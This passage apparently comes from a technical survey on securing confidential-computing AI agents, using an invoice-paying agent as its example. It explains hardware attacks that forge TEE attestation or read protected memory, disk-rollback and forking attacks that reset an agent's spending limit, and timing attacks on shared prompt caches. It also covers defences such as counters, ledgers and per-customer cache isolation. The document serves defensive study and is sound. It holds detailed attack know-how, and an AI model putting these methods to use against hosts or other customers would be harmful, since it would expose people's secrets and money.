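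TDX has two integrity modes, and the mode determines which attacks work. Logical integrity is the default. Cryptographic integrity adds an authentication code, so a block written under one CVM's key fails the check when the processor reads it with another CVM's key.

| Result on TDX | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Read another CVM's memory | Demonstrated | Not demonstrated |
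| Switch another CVM into debug mode | 50% chance per attempt | Blocked, because the two CVMs have different keys |
| Forge the launch measurement of the attacker's own CVM | Works | Works |

The stronger mode would therefore protect the genuine invoice agent from the debug attack, but it would not stop an impostor from passing attestation.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. DDRop also works against Intel's server version of SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. De Meulemeester and colleagues report interference with protected virtual machines on AMD, and report the debug attack and the forged measurement for TDX.

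### Mior: control of the host is enough

*CacheWarp*, a 2024 attack on SEV-SNP, brings back old data with software alone, so the attacker needs no interposer. It interrupts a CVM at a chosen moment and discards changes in the processor's cache before they reach memory.

*Mior* (2026), another CCS paper, also presents its attack as software-only. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server), as well as a PCIe device such as a graphics card. A host operator normally has all of these, and a server built for AI already contains graphics cards.

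Mior exploits the moment when AMD's security processor fills in the table of page owners. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains how the researchers, from ETH Zurich, changed the chip's internal routing:

1. The security processor writes the table's first entries, but they go to the memory of a graphics card instead of main memory.
2. The researchers believe that the security processor then reads the entries back to check them. The card returns the values it received, so startup finishes without an error.
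3. Part of the real table in main memory remains uninitialized, including the entry that should protect the table itself.
4. The hypervisor can now rewrite the table and remove the protection from any CVM.

The researchers used this to enable debugging on a CVM where it was forbidden, then read and changed the CVM's memory. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, they gave a malicious CVM the measurement of a harmless one, so its signed reports described the wrong software. Both tests succeeded with ciphertext hiding enabled. A host operator could use the first method to read the agent's bank login or change an account number in memory, and could use the second to replace the agent.

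The researchers tested one processor, the Zen 5 EPYC 9135, on a machine whose BIOS they had modified to leave its routing settings unlocked. They argue that this is fair because AMD tells customers not to trust the BIOS. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but did not test them, because they had no machine with those chips whose BIOS they could change.

AMD is patching the flaw behind Mior. It lists new firmware for the security processor dated 12 August 2026 and planned to send platform firmware to server makers in December. Customers can refuse to release secrets unless an attestation report lists the repaired firmware. Patching may not end such attacks, because three others, Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus, also misconfigure the connections inside AMD's chips, each through a different flaw.

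The check on firmware versions also depends on AMD's signing secrets. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to use software alone to extract the root seed for the attestation keys on EPYC Milan, an older AMD processor. AMD derives a different key for each firmware version, so someone with the seed could run a version with known flaws and sign its attestation reports with the key for a patched version.

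The Hacker News also covers Skyfall, an attack from ETH Zurich and Google that needs only control of the hypervisor. The attacker makes a CVM fail to start, which leaves part of the CVM's saved state in the processor's cache. The attacker then recovers that state through a timing leak. The researchers obtained a disk-encryption key from a test CVM, although they had changed its kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They say a real attacker could step through the program until the key appeared. For the invoice agent, such a key would open the document store.

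The table compares the attacks on memory and attestation. All of them also require control of the host's software.

| Attack | Additional access | Platform | What the researchers obtained | What the invoice agent could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Brief access to a memory module, or none if its settings are unlocked | SEV-SNP | Forged attestation | Secrets sent to an altered copy |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 interposer, under $50 | SGX and SEV-SNP | Enclave plaintext; false SEV-SNP attestation | Secrets sent to an altered copy on an older AMD server |
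| WireTap | DDR4 interposer, under $1,000 | SGX | Signing key and forged SGX reports | Nothing directly, because it runs in a CVM |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 interposer, under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | Intel certification key; an application's signing key on AMD | Everything sent to an impostor on Intel; possibly its connection key on AMD |
| DDRop | DDR5 interposer, $159 in parts | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | On TDX, plaintext memory and a forged measurement | Data in memory, or secrets sent to an altered copy |
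| Mior | BIOS and a PCIe device | SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Power to read and change memory; forged measurement | Data in memory, payment details or secrets sent to an altered copy |

### Bit flips in GPU memory

Attackers can also corrupt data in memory with a Rowhammer attack, in which a program accesses one row of memory so often that the electrical disturbance changes bits in a neighbouring row. A common defence is error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair small errors.

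*Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) reports on GPUThor, a September 2026 attack on NVIDIA workstation GPUs that casts doubt on whether ECC is a sufficient defense against Rowhammer. The article does not identify a confidential GPU among the targets, and results on workstation cards do not establish that an H100 or B200 in confidential mode is vulnerable.

A successful bit flip on an H100 could still be serious because the GPU's memory is unencrypted. A flip in the model's weights would change only that bit, whereas in encrypted memory it would scramble a whole block. The invoice agent might then misread an invoice even though no outsider had read its data. The attacker would first need a way to run code on the same GPU, which is difficult for a co-tenant if the CVM has the GPU to itself.

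### The dispute over physical access

AMD does not plan to fix TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel also considers physical attacks out of scope and has told them that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors. For attacks that use aliases, such as Battering RAM, Intel has pointed customers to cryptographic integrity, which is available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors.

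De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff have physical access to the machines. A technician or contractor could install the interposer in minutes. Someone could also hide one in a server before delivery, or a government could compel the provider to grant access.

The manufacturers are right that their technical documents exclude these attacks, but this leaves customers to assess the risk themselves. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that customers must judge a machine's surroundings separately, since the attestation report does not cover them.

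The risk from these attacks depends on who runs the machine. A large cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose, so the most likely attacker there is a rogue employee. In a blockchain network that anyone can join, the attacker may own the server and can work on it undisturbed. The invoice agent's company would be safer with the large provider, but only if it can verify that it is connected to that provider's machines.

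TEE.fail makes it harder to establish that an agent is running in a guarded data centre, because an attacker can buy a server, extract its certification key at home and use forged reports to pose as such an agent. Even perfect security at a company's own provider would not prevent this.

Chuang and colleagues recommend checking a machine's location or accepting only processors on a list of those known to be in secure buildings. Several blockchain projects are introducing such checks. Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor, which serves a similar purpose, works even against forged reports because the manufacturer's certificate ties a stolen key to the identifier of the chip it came from.

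## Storage snapshots and rollback

An attacker needs special hardware or deep control of the processor to feed a server stale data from memory, but feeding it stale data from disk takes much less effort. The host operator can copy the disk of the invoice agent's confidential virtual machine (CVM) at any time and restore it later. Cloud companies routinely make such copies, called snapshots, as backups. Returning a system to an earlier snapshot is called a rollback, and it can do harm even if the host cannot read the snapshot.

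The agent's disk holds its conversation history, the contracts and old invoices, the bank login, a running total of its spending, and an audit log of its payments. The agent needs all of these after a restart, when the CVM's memory is empty.

### Getting the key to the disk

Many Linux CVMs encrypt their disks with a format called LUKS2. A volume key encrypts the data, and a header at the start of the disk stores that key, encrypted under a password or other secret. The CVM has to obtain this secret each time it starts. After passing attestation, it can get the secret from a key service of the kind Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. Alternatively, the owner can seal the secret to a virtual Trusted Platform Module (vTPM), a software version of a security chip. The vTPM releases the secret only if the startup software matches expected values.

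Red Hat's *Confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (2026) describes two hypothetical ways a host might get around a vTPM. Machines started from the same public operating-system image can have identical startup values, so the host might attach the agent's vTPM to a copy of the image that it can log in to, and obtain the secret there. The host could also encrypt a disk with a key it knows and seal that key to the agent's vTPM. The CVM would then unlock the disk as usual, even though the host also had the key. Red Hat's remedies are to release the secret only early in startup, before anyone can log in, and to keep signed evidence of where the key was created.

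Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) reports a more direct flaw in eight confidential computing systems, which trusted the LUKS2 header even though the host can edit it. The header specifies the cipher for the data, and one permitted choice is a null cipher, which leaves data unchanged. By writing this choice into the header, the host could make the CVM store everything in plain text while treating the disk as encrypted. If the header also specified a null cipher for the stored key, any password would unlock that key, so the host would not need to know any of the CVM's secrets. The invoice agent would then pass attestation and write its bank login to a disk the host could read.

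Trail of Bits found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. Its severity score is 8.3 out of 10 in Edgeless Systems' Constellation (INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58356*) and 8.5 in dstack (INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59054*). Seven of the eight projects issued fixes, and the eighth, Confidential Containers, was not yet using the affected code in production. All the fixes check the header before use. Two use a cryptographic code that detects any change to it, and five check that its settings are safe. The CVM should first copy the header into protected memory, or the host could change it after the check but before use. LUKS2's own software now rejects null ciphers for the stored key if there is a password, but still accepts them for the data, to stay compatible with older disks.

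### Why an old disk passes every check

Even with a repaired header, the host can still roll back stored data. By default, LUKS2 has no integrity check, and the host can restore old data in pieces as small as 16 bytes. Authenticated encryption would detect altered data, but it would still accept old data restored with its old tag. The authentication codes that TDX can add to memory have the same limitation.

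While the CVM is running, it can detect a rollback by keeping a hash of the latest disk contents in protected memory. The host can get around this by crashing the CVM first, which erases the hash. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) explains that a program restarting after such an attack cannot tell it from an ordinary crash. Attestation does not help because it measures the code, not the age of the data, so the key service still releases the key to the approved agent. Red Hat wrote in May 2026 that Linux seemed to have no good mechanism against these rollbacks.

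### A $10,000 limit

Suppose the company allows the agent to spend $10,000 a month. The host takes a snapshot on the first day, before the agent has paid anything. By the twentieth, the agent has spent $9,000. The host then crashes the CVM and restores the snapshot.

| Moment | Spending on the agent's record | Amount the agent thinks it has left | Real spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |
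| Before the crash | $9,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| After the restore | $0 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| After using the limit again | $10,000 | $0 | $19,000 |

The host can repeat this. If the agent uses its whole limit after each of r restores, then

total spending = $9,000 + r × $10,000

Three restores would bring the total to $39,000. The host would profit only if some of the money reached it, for example through a supplier it controls. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same attack with a bank account run by an SGX enclave. The account starts with 300, and the enclave pays out all of it. A rollback then restores the balance to 300, and the enclave makes another payment.

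The company could ask the bank to enforce the limit too, since the host cannot roll back the bank's records. That would not protect permissions stored only on the agent's disk. If in June the company withdrew the agent's permission to pay a fraudulent supplier, restoring a snapshot from May would bring that permission back. *ACRFence* (2026), a paper on agents restored from saved states, cites a similar problem in HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets, where single-use access tokens reappeared after a snapshot was restored.

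*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a rule for legitimate restores. In simplified form,

restored memory = Pₜ( memory at the time of the snapshot )

where Pₜ applies every deletion and revocation in force at the present time t. This works only if the list of revocations is itself current. If it is on the same disk, the host rolls it back with everything else.

The host can also start two copies of the agent from one snapshot. *Narrator* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) calls this a forking attack. It doesn't require old data. If the host copies the disk when the agent has $1,000 left, both copies start with the latest state and each can spend $1,000. Both run approved code and can produce valid attestation reports. The host can then send them different invoices, so their memories and audit logs diverge.

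### Restores that pay twice by accident

Rollback can also cause losses when nobody is attacking. Many agent frameworks save checkpoints so that an agent can resume after a fault. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) tests this on an invoice-payment workflow built in LangGraph, a common framework. The workflow saved a checkpoint after the user approved a payment, then sent the payment but stopped before recording it. When it resumed from the checkpoint, it paid again under the same approval.

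Banks can usually catch duplicate payment requests if they have the same reference number. *ACRFence* explains that this may fail with an agent because, after a restore, the language model can write a different reference number, and the bank then treats the second request as a new payment. The paper surveyed 12 agent frameworks, and none guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. Users of OpenClaw, for example, had reported six problems of this type, and users of Claude Code five. These reports show that the problem occurs but not how often.

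The payment software should therefore choose the reference number, save it before contacting the bank, and reuse it after a restart. Even this fails if a host restores a snapshot taken before the software saved the number. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any rollback mechanism. It warns that recovery can re-send a payment or restore a revoked permission.

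### Counters in hardware

The usual defence is to keep a small piece of information where the host cannot rewind it. A monotonic counter is a number that can only go up. Each time the agent saves its state, it advances the counter and stores the new value with the state. After a restart, it accepts the disk only if

value stored with the state = value of the counter

In the spending example, the snapshot might contain 0 while the counter stands at 30, so the agent would refuse to run.

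A physical Trusted Platform Module (TPM) has monotonic counters, but the TPM specification only requires them to support at least one increment every five seconds, according to *Memoir*, by Parno, Lorch and colleagues. Programs can instead write to the chip's permanent memory, which is expected to last about 100,000 writes. At one write a second, it would wear out in less than 28 hours.

Intel once offered monotonic counters for SGX, but Matetic and colleagues found that they failed after 1.05 million writes, which takes about three days at four updates a second. Reinstalling Intel's supporting software or removing the battery that preserves the BIOS settings deleted all the counters. Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* confirms that the company has dropped support for the counters on Linux and says that some cloud providers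 use a TPM instead.

A slow counter would be adequate for the invoice agent. At 500 payments a day and one write per payment, 100,000 writes would last 200 days. Control of the counter is a harder problem, because a rented CVM usually has a vTPM, and the provider may be able to roll back the vTPM's own saved state.

### A crash at the wrong moment

Saving the state and advancing the counter are separate steps, and the machine can crash between them. Suppose both the counter and the saved state are at 41, and the agent is about to save state 42.

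If the agent advances the counter and then crashes before saving the new state, the counter is at 42 but the newest state on disk is numbered 41. This looks exactly like a rollback. Parno and colleagues point out that the program could then never run again, because no saved state matches the counter.

If the agent saves the state before incrementing the counter and crashes in between, the saved state is numbered 42 but the counter is still at 41. To recover, the agent has to accept a state that does not match the counter. The host can exploit this by repeatedly crashing the agent and giving it a different invoice each time, producing several valid states numbered 42. Niu and colleagues conclude that this order is vulnerable to forking. They store a hash of the state instead of a number, so only one version can match.

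Memoir, a system designed before SGX existed, stores a summary of all the requests the program has received. After a crash, the host may replay the last request but cannot substitute another. Replaying is safe because the program is deterministic, so the same request always produces the same result. To meet this condition, an agent would have to save the random seed its model uses to choose words, and the GPU would have to compute identical results the second time.

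*Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) solves the problem with a ledger, a list that programs can add entries to but not remove them from. The program first saves its new state with a signature and the number of the next ledger entry, then adds a hash of the state to the ledger. If it crashes in between, the saved state is exactly one step ahead of the ledger. After restarting, the program checks the signature and adds the missing entry. The ledger accepts only one entry with each number, so trying to add it twice does no harm.

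The agent should save the new total and the reference number, complete the ledger entry, and only then contact the bank to make the payment. If it paid first, the host could crash it before the record was safe.

### Counters and ledgers on other machines

Angel and colleagues keep the end of the ledger in the memory of several small programs, called endorsers, each in its own TEE. The endorsers have no command for returning to an earlier state. To read the latest entry, the agent sends a nonce, and each endorser signs the nonce together with the entry. The agent accepts the answer only if a majority of endorsers agree. Any two majorities share at least one endorser, so an endorser that saw the latest update always takes part.

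ROTE spreads counters over several SGX machines in a similar way, but allows for some of them to be compromised. With f compromised machines and u that do not respond, the group needs

n = f + 2u + 1

machines, and each update needs answers from f + u + 1 of them. If f and u are both 1, the group has four machines and an update needs three. Any two sets of three share at least two machines, and only one of those can be compromised, so at least one honest machine remembers the latest value.

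Niu and colleagues later found a flaw in the procedure ROTE uses when a machine restarts, which could still let an attacker carry out rollback and forking attacks. ROTE also needs a trusted administrator to set up the group. Niu and colleagues' own system, Narrator, fixes the flaw and uses a blockchain to set up its group, but not for everyday updates, because blockchains are slow.

These systems require changes to the application. Angel and colleagues needed three person-months to adapt a distributed file system to Nimble. ROLLBACCINE avoids this by working underneath the file system. It copies every disk write to a second CVM and keeps hashes of the disk's contents in protected memory. When a program requires data to reach the disk before it continues, ROLLBACCINE waits for the second machine to confirm. It copies other writes in the background. After a rollback, the first machine retrieves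 the missing data from the second. The first machine also gets a new identity at each restart, so the host cannot keep the supposedly crashed copy running beside it.

| Defence | What remembers the latest state | Measured cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM counter | Security chip | About 97 milliseconds per update | A crash can lock the program |
| SGX counter | Memory chip outside the processor | 80 to 250 milliseconds per update | Wears out; no longer available on Linux |
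| Memoir | TPM | 76 milliseconds per request | Program must be deterministic |
| ROTE | Other SGX machines | 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network | Flaw in restart; trusted administrator |
| Narrator | Other TEE machines | 3 to 8 milliseconds with five machines | Needs a blockchain for setup |
| Nimble | Majority of endorsers | About 3 milliseconds, or 30 to 40 for writes using Azure storage | Application must change |
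| ROLLBACCINE | Second CVM | Up to 19% in most tests; 71% less throughput for a mail server | Stops if it cannot reach enough machines |

All these figures come from work on ordinary programs such as password checkers, databases and file systems. A few milliseconds should add little to the running time of an agent whose model takes seconds to read a contract, though agents that save every intermediate step would incur this delay more often.

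Faster settings can weaken rollback protection. To reduce delays, Angel and colleagues had Nimble add a ledger entry only once every 100 file-system operations, which left tens of milliseconds in which an attacker could undo recent changes. When Chu and colleagues ran Nimble without this batching, their own system, ROLLBACCINE, handled writes 208 times faster. The comparison comes from a rival team and one benchmark, but it shows how much Nimble's speed there depended on batching.

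These defences also assume that the TEEs work. Angel and colleagues exclude physical attacks because customers of confidential computing already accept that risk. Since a client recognizes endorsers by their attestation reports, a host that can forge reports could present its own program as an endorser. A provider that controls every machine can also shut down the whole group. ROLLBACCINE then does not resume with data that may be stale, so the agent stops making payments but does not overspend. Hosting the second machine with another cloud company would let the agent recover, but the connection would be slower.

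A company may still want to roll back on purpose, for instance after a faulty update corrupts the document store, but a strict counter would prevent this. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) proposes Rebound, a system that permits rollbacks authorized by a policy and blocks the rest. For the invoice agent, such a policy could let the company restore old contracts but not an earlier spending total.

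### Repeated random numbers

A snapshot can also contain the state of a random-number generator. Memoir's snapshots include it because a replayed request must produce the same result as before. If a program resumes from such a snapshot and receives a different request, it reuses the same random numbers for that request.

This is especially dangerous for digital signatures. In ECDSA, a common signature method, the signer combines the hash h of a message with a private key d and a new secret number k:

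s = (h + r·d) / k

The arithmetic is modular, and r is a public value that depends on the nonce k. One signature gives one equation with two unknowns, k and the private key d. If the agent signs two different payment orders with the same k, anyone who sees both signed orders can solve the two equations for d.

Rolling back the disk alone would not normally make a program repeat k, the random number used in a signature, because Linux collects new randomness from the processor when it starts. The risk is greater when a program saves the state of its own random number generator, or when a system restores a saved copy of memory. A program can reduce the risk by adding new randomness after every restore, or by calculating k from the message and the private key so that different messages get different values. Parno and colleagues avoid the problem by refusing any request that differs from the original.

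After a restore, the agent needs new random numbers for its cryptography but must reuse the old reference number for its payment. Software that treats both as ordinary random values will get one of them wrong.

### Long-term memory and vector stores

An agent's long-term memory is often a vector store, which represents each passage of text as a list of numbers. Encryption hides the numbers but not how much space they take. If a store uses 1,024 four-byte numbers for each passage, every new passage adds 4,096 bytes, plus the text and index. Someone who controls the host and sees the store grow by about 4 megabytes could guess that the company added around a thousand passages.

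The pattern of reads may reveal more. To answer a question, the software follows an index from one group of similar passages to another. If the index is on disk, the software may read many of the same blocks for two questions about the same supplier. A host that submitted its own invoice could note which blocks the agent read, then watch for later reads of those blocks. This is an inference from how such indexes work, and the closest direct evidence concerns ordinary disks. Red Hat notes that LUKS2 keeps data in predictable places and, like server memory encryption, lets an observer recognize repeated values.

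If the store is small enough, loading all of it into the CVM's memory at startup would hide individual reads. Oblivious RAM could protect a larger store by rearranging data and adding extra reads to disguise which item a program is reading, but it makes each search slower.

Few systems yet protect this kind of memory. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes AgentStore, the storage part of Omega. AgentStore keeps an encrypted log for each application, which agents add to as they work. A trusted counter numbers each entry, so Omega can detect altered or stale entries when it reads the log back. AgentStore therefore inherits the counter's limits. Developers can build long-term memory on the log, but a searchable vector store would need further protection for its index. *MemTrust* is broader in scope, but the survey by Forough and colleagues, which includes Omega, still lists TEE-backed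 memory isolation among the open problems for agents.

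## Timing experiments on shared servers

The invoice agent has so far had a GPU to itself. It would sit idle for much of the day, so the company might prefer to rent a share of a model that many customers use. Shared services save money by reusing work and running several customers' jobs on one machine. Both practices make one customer's response times depend on what other customers are doing. The attacker is usually a co-tenant or an ordinary account holder, with far less power than the host operator.

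Most researchers who measured these timing leaks did not use a TEE. A TEE hides the contents of memory but not how long a reply takes, so some of their results should also apply to confidential services. Others depend on hardware or software that two confidential virtual machines (CVMs) would not share.

### Testing guesses against a prompt cache

A language model must process the whole prompt before producing the first token of its answer. If a later prompt starts with the same tokens, the server can reuse the KV cache for that shared opening, called the prefix, and compute only the rest. The match has to begin at the first token because the cached results for each token depend on all the tokens before it.

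*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured the effect of prefix caching on response time on an NVIDIA A100 without a TEE. With a prefix of 2,119 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model took 149.6 milliseconds to produce its first token if the prefix was new and 32.8 milliseconds if it was cached. On average, each cached token saved about 0.055 milliseconds.

Suppose the invoice agent's prompts begin with a supplier's name, followed by about 2,000 tokens of standard contract terms that a rival company can also obtain. The rival has an account with the same service and sends prompts with the same terms but different supplier names. The times in this invented example are close to Addagada's measurements.

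| Supplier named in the rival's prompt | Time to first token |
|---|---|
| Northgate Paper | 151 ms |
| Harrow Freight | 148 ms |
| Ellis Tooling | 33 ms |

A wrong name makes the server recompute all the terms that follow it. The fast third reply therefore suggests that another customer has recently sent a prompt about Ellis Tooling. The rival cannot confirm this by repeating the test, because its own prompt is now cached and the reply would be fast either way.

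Recovering unknown text this way is much harder than confirming a guess. Many servers match prompts in blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker who knows nothing about the next block has to guess all 16 at once. A vocabulary of 152,000 tokens gives about 10⁸³ possibilities. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), an early paper on these attacks, recommended sharing only groups of several tokens as a defence.

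Addagada points out that large blocks offer little protection if the attacker knows the template around a secret. An eight-digit account number has only 10⁸ possible values, and checking whether a given number is in the cache takes a single request. Someone with a list of suppliers' account numbers could test which ones the invoice agent had recently handled. However, the signal would be weak if little known text followed the number, since each extra 16-token block saves only about 0.9 milliseconds.

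### How well the attacks work

In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran three published attacks against SGLang, a common program for serving language models, running without a TEE. One attack tried to identify the first token of a hidden name from 467 candidates, using only the time the server took to return its first token. It succeeded 92.4 per cent of the time on a 14-billion-parameter model, 33.4 per cent on an 8-billion-parameter model and 6.2 per cent on a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Larger models take longer to process a prompt, which widens the time gap between cached and uncached replies.

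Another attack used the order of replies. SGLang serves the request with the longest cached match first, so an attacker can submit many guesses together and see which one is answered first. With up to 10,000 guesses, this attack recovered 68 to 82 per cent of the hidden tokens.

A quiet laboratory server makes such attacks look more reliable than they would be in practice. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, tested a live server that other people were using, also without a TEE. The study measured the strength of the signal as

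d = (average uncached time − average cached time) / typical variation

When two artificial users began sending requests continuously, d fell from 0.78 to 0.21. Adding more users caused no detectable further drop. The cached reply was the faster of a pair 79 per cent of the time without the extra load and 63 per cent of the time with it.

This slows the attack but does not stop it. If the comparisons were independent, taking the majority result of nine would raise the success rate from 63 to about 80 per cent. The attacker would have to make the cache discard each guess before testing it again, for example by flooding the server with unrelated prompts.

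None of these attacks involves reading the server's memory. If a confidential service shared one cache among all its customers, encrypting the cache would not stop a customer from timing its own replies.

### What providers changed

For *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues at Stanford, who are separate from the groups behind TLSLatch and the H100 study, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another then sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent. The team compared response times for 250 such repeats and 250 new prompts, and counted a difference only if the probability of it arising by chance was below 1 in 100 million.

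Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for its embedding model. Its chat model shared a cache only within each customer's organization, as OpenAI's documentation stated. After the team reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organizations or correcting their documentation.

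Gu and colleagues also tried to extract prompts one token at a time and failed. They could not reliably detect a single additional cached token, and one wrong token ruins every later guess. In their audit, they did not consider whether any provider used a TEE.

A router can undo providers' fixes for cache sharing between customers. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025, again without considering TEEs. All three kept different accounts' caches apart when customers connected directly. When customers went through OpenRouter, which used its own account with each provider, the provider treated them as one organization and let them share a cache.

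The evidence of sharing was strong for Groq and Fireworks. Groq's replies included the number of tokens that had come from the cache, so an attacker did not need to measure response times. For OpenAI, only 4.8 per cent of requests showed sharing, well below the study's 50 per cent threshold. But two prompts of random letters would almost never match by chance, so even a few matches are hard to explain without some sharing. Customers who gave OpenRouter their own account keys for each provider got separate caches again.

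### Keeping caches apart

The simplest defence gives each customer a separate cache. A server usually finds cached blocks by a key that it computes from the text. It can add a secret value for each customer to the first key:

key₁ = Hash( customer's secret ‖ block 1 )

key₂ = Hash( key₁ ‖ block 2 )

Each key includes the one before it, so giving each customer a different first key makes all their later keys different too. Two customers who send the same prompt then never reuse each other's cached work. vLLM, another common serving program, offers this option.

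The drawback is that the server has to reprocess the same standard instructions for every customer. The table compares this defence with more selective ones. One of these, SafeKV, uses a classifier to decide which prompts are sensitive. Its figures come from its developers, as quoted by Abu Bakar.

| Defence | Effect on the wait for the first token |
|---|---|
| Separate cache for every customer | 44 to 46% longer on a 14-billion-parameter model |
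| SafeKV: separate caches for sensitive prompts only | 11.74% overhead on a 235-billion-parameter model, down from 50.41% |
| Delay every reply to a sensitive prompt | 417 ms instead of 149 ms |
| Mirage: delay replies only after suspicious guessing | 150 ms normally, 418 ms during an attack |
| Share the standard opening and separate the rest | Estimated to keep 93% of the time saved by full sharing |

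Yan and Zhang's Mirage checks whether someone is trying many continuations of the same sensitive opening. If so, it delays every reply to prompts with that opening, including those from honest users. The GPU still reuses the cached work, so it can serve other requests during the delay. On an 8-billion-parameter model, this let the server handle about 1.6 times as many requests as it did with separate caches.

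Mirage holds back a reply after the GPU has finished it, which hides the signal from customers but not necessarily from the host operator. A host that can see when data leaves the GPU could time the real work. Yan and Zhang assume a trustworthy server, so they did not test this.

The last defence in the table adds the customer's secret at the first block that contains private text. The 93 per cent estimate assumes an opening of 2,000 shared tokens followed by 119 private ones. With 1,500 shared tokens, the estimate falls to about 63 per cent. Addagada evaluated this defence only in simulation.

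Some services also have a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer to any question with a similar meaning. A match skips the model, so the time difference is larger. In Yan and Zhang's tests, again without a TEE, an attacker could tell whether someone had asked about a given medical topic 99 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding a secret to a key does not help because the cache matches questions by meaning, so the service has to keep a separate index for each customer.

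A private model would not fully solve this problem for the invoice agent. If a supplier's billing agent can send messages to the invoice agent and time the answers, the supplier could test guesses about the company's other suppliers. The company should therefore separate the cache by supplier as well.

### Predictable text arrives faster

Caching speeds up the start of a reply, and speculative decoding speeds up the rest. A model normally makes one pass through its weights for each token it writes. With speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the draft up to the first mistake and adds one token of its own. If the draft has k tokens and each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of tokens per pass is

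(1 − pᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − p)

With four drafted tokens, each pass produces an average of 4.1 tokens if p is 0.9 and 1.9 if p is 0.5. Routine phrases therefore arrive about twice as fast as text that the small model predicts poorly.

An observer can learn something about an encrypted reply from changes in its speed. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, monitored encrypted traffic between users and models. On open-source systems, they could identify the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding, with more than 90 per cent precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish between specific messages or infer the user's language. On open-source systems only, an attacker who could also interact with the system recovered phone and credit card numbers from messages.

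These services did not use a TEE. Moving the model into one would not change the result if the service still sent each token as soon as the model produced it. The service could release tokens at a fixed rate instead, but users would then lose much of the speed the technique is meant to provide.

The total time a reply takes also reveals its approximate length. *Time Will Tell* (2024) uses this to infer private facts that affect length, such as the language of a translation or the category a model assigns to a text. A remote attack on GPT-4o through OpenAI's ordinary service succeeded 74.7 per cent of the time. If the invoice agent wrote one line to approve an invoice and several paragraphs to query one, its response time would reveal its decision.

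### Partitions of a single GPU

Unlike the attackers described so far, a co-tenant on the same hardware may not need to send requests to the model or watch its traffic. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a GPU into partitions, each with its own computing units and memory, which a cloud company can rent to different customers. Nazaraliyev and colleagues looked for leaks between two such partitions on the GH200, a chip that combines a CPU and a GPU.

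The GH200 counts how often the GPU reads each region of the CPU's memory. After 256 reads, the hardware notifies the driver, which moves the busy page into the GPU's own memory. The partitions share the 256 hardware counters and the driver. A spy can therefore read one of its own pages 256 times and measure how long the driver takes to move it. The spy can normally make another 20 to 30 reads before the page moves, but the wait is longer if the neighbour is keeping the driver busy.

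The researchers recorded these delays while a neighbour ran one of 20 language models, and trained a classifier to identify the model from them. The classifier was right about 94 per cent of the time. When they trained it on one cloud company's machine and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent expected from guessing.

They also estimated the total number of tokens in the neighbour's prompt and the model's answer, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The test used 20 prompts and a 1-billion-parameter model that handled one prompt at a time. The method relied on seeing the model's program start and shut down. A commercial server keeps its model loaded between requests, so the method would probably not work there without changes.

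NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider the leak a security issue, because it is coarse and customers who distrust each other do not share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack does not need a shared NVLink connection. They suggested giving each partition its own counters and its own driver, but did not measure the overhead.

No TEE was involved, and the two tenants ran in containers that shared one driver. Two CVMs would each have their own driver, which should remove the delays that the spy measured. The shared counters could still leak information if two CVMs used partitions of the same GPU. The timing differences that Gu, Valdez and colleagues found on the H100 are separate, since they arise in a single CVM's own driver.

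GPU scheduling can also leak information. In an experiment without a TEE, *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a program sharing the GPU could tell from timing which of two private settings an agent was using.

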